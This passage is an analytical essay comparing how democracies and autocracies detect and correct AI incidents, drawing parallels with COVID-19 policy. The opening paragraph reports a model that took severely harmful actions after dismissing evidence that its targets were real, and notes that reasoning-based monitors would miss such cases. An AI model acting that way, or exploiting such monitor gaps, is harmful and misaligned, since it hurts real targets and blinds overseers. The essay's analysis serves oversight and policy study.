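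Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of automated monitor would have missed this case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A count that depends on such monitors will be too low for the cases that matter most.

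Independent recounts could partly replace excess mortality. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate searches, and the same method could apply to accidents:

estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If a company finds 20 accidents, an outside team finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The lists contain only 25 different accidents, so about five remain undiscovered. The method fails if both searches overlook the same kind of accident, and it requires the company to open its records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks, and its employees may share confidential information.

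The link between democracy and honest counting was the best-supported result from the pandemic, but it should be weaker for AI. It depended on published death records, journalists and courts, whereas private companies own most of the relevant records on AI. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which helps outsiders test them independently. Frontier Security, for example, could test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's help. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but outsiders need leaks, lawsuits or voluntary access to learn what it has already done inside the company, and these are all easier to get in a democracy.

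### Which governments have changed course?

Few governments have reversed an AI policy because it had gone badly. Trump revoked the earlier American order after taking office, not after an accident. The September agreement and the voluntary tests restored a little oversight but left companies largely in charge. The EU postponed its high-risk rules before anyone could see their results. The same amendment contains its clearest response to actual harm, a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. China softened its draft rules for generative AI in 2023 after companies objected, before the rules had taken effect.

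Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that China's controls will swing between strictness and sudden relaxation, citing the end of zero-COVID as an example. Their theory is about political surveillance, but it would be dangerous if Beijing similarly lifted AI safety controls suddenly because they had become too burdensome.

Members of the US Congress have proposed several corrections, including a bill that would require developers to report safety incidents and another that would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch. Kornbluh interprets the November 2026 midterm elections as a demand for such laws, although voters had many other concerns. Companies have moved faster by pausing or delaying training, though they can reverse these decisions as easily as they announced them. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic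 postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, Liu reports.

Whether governments corrected their pandemic policies depended more on leadership than on regime type, and the same should be true of AI policy. Elections may help even less with AI than they did in the pandemic, because AI can change greatly between one vote and the next.

Earlier research and money mattered more than the form of government in inventing remedies for the pandemic, and the same is probably true for AI. Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 case, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic found some evidence that more alignment training had helped. In China, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. Remedies of this kind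 are easy to copy, so hoarding should be less of a problem than it was with vaccines.

### Reporting across borders

AI has no global counterpart to the 24-hour reporting duty in the International Health Regulations. Such a duty would need an agreed definition of an AI incident to establish when the deadline starts. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared way of reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents.

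The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 made a modest start. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories recognize the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, but they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and set no deadline. The governments went further than the health rules in one respect, by promising whistleblowers confidential channels they can use without fear of retaliation. Such protection could have helped the doctors in Wuhan, but the promise does not bind the United States or China, where most of the leading developers work.

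Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. His term ends in December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

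China supports a UN-led framework, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework*, but the United States does not. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*. China's support is welcome but proves little about how it would behave, because it had also accepted the health rules before it withheld news from Wuhan. American companies have published more about their failures than Chinese ones, but the US government refuses to make such reports an international duty. A treaty would need countries both to be open about failures and to accept a duty to report them, and neither country currently does both.

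### The best case for each side

The strongest argument for autocracy is that AI safety depends on controlling a few powerful organizations. A capable autocracy could halt dangerous work overnight, without waiting for a legislature or persuading the public, and could keep the order in force despite lobbying. China already has the registry and the officials to do this, and it used the same kind of authority to keep COVID-19 deaths very low in 2020 and 2021. The United States has left AI safety largely to companies that profit from moving quickly. But the argument holds only if the ruler hears about the danger and wants to stop it. A ruler who expects AI to bring military superiority could use the same authority to speed up its development and silence anyone who objects.

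Defenders of democracy can reply that the main difficulty is finding out what has gone wrong inside a secretive organization. In 2026 one American company's disclosure led another to search its records, outside experts challenged the companies' accounts, and a British government institute published damaging results from its own tests. Journalists, opposition politicians and injured parties can then demand changes. In Wuhan, a few weeks of enforced silence did great damage. This defense is weaker because knowledge has not yet led to much binding regulation, especially in the United States. Western governments similarly had ample warning of COVID-19 in February 2020 and failed to use it.

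Openness also helps more in some kinds of catastrophe than in others. If serious accidents come one after another and people survive them, as in 2026, openness gives democracies a chance to learn. But if the first great failure is sudden and irreversible, an honest account afterward will not help, and the outcome will depend on whether someone stops the dangerous project beforehand.
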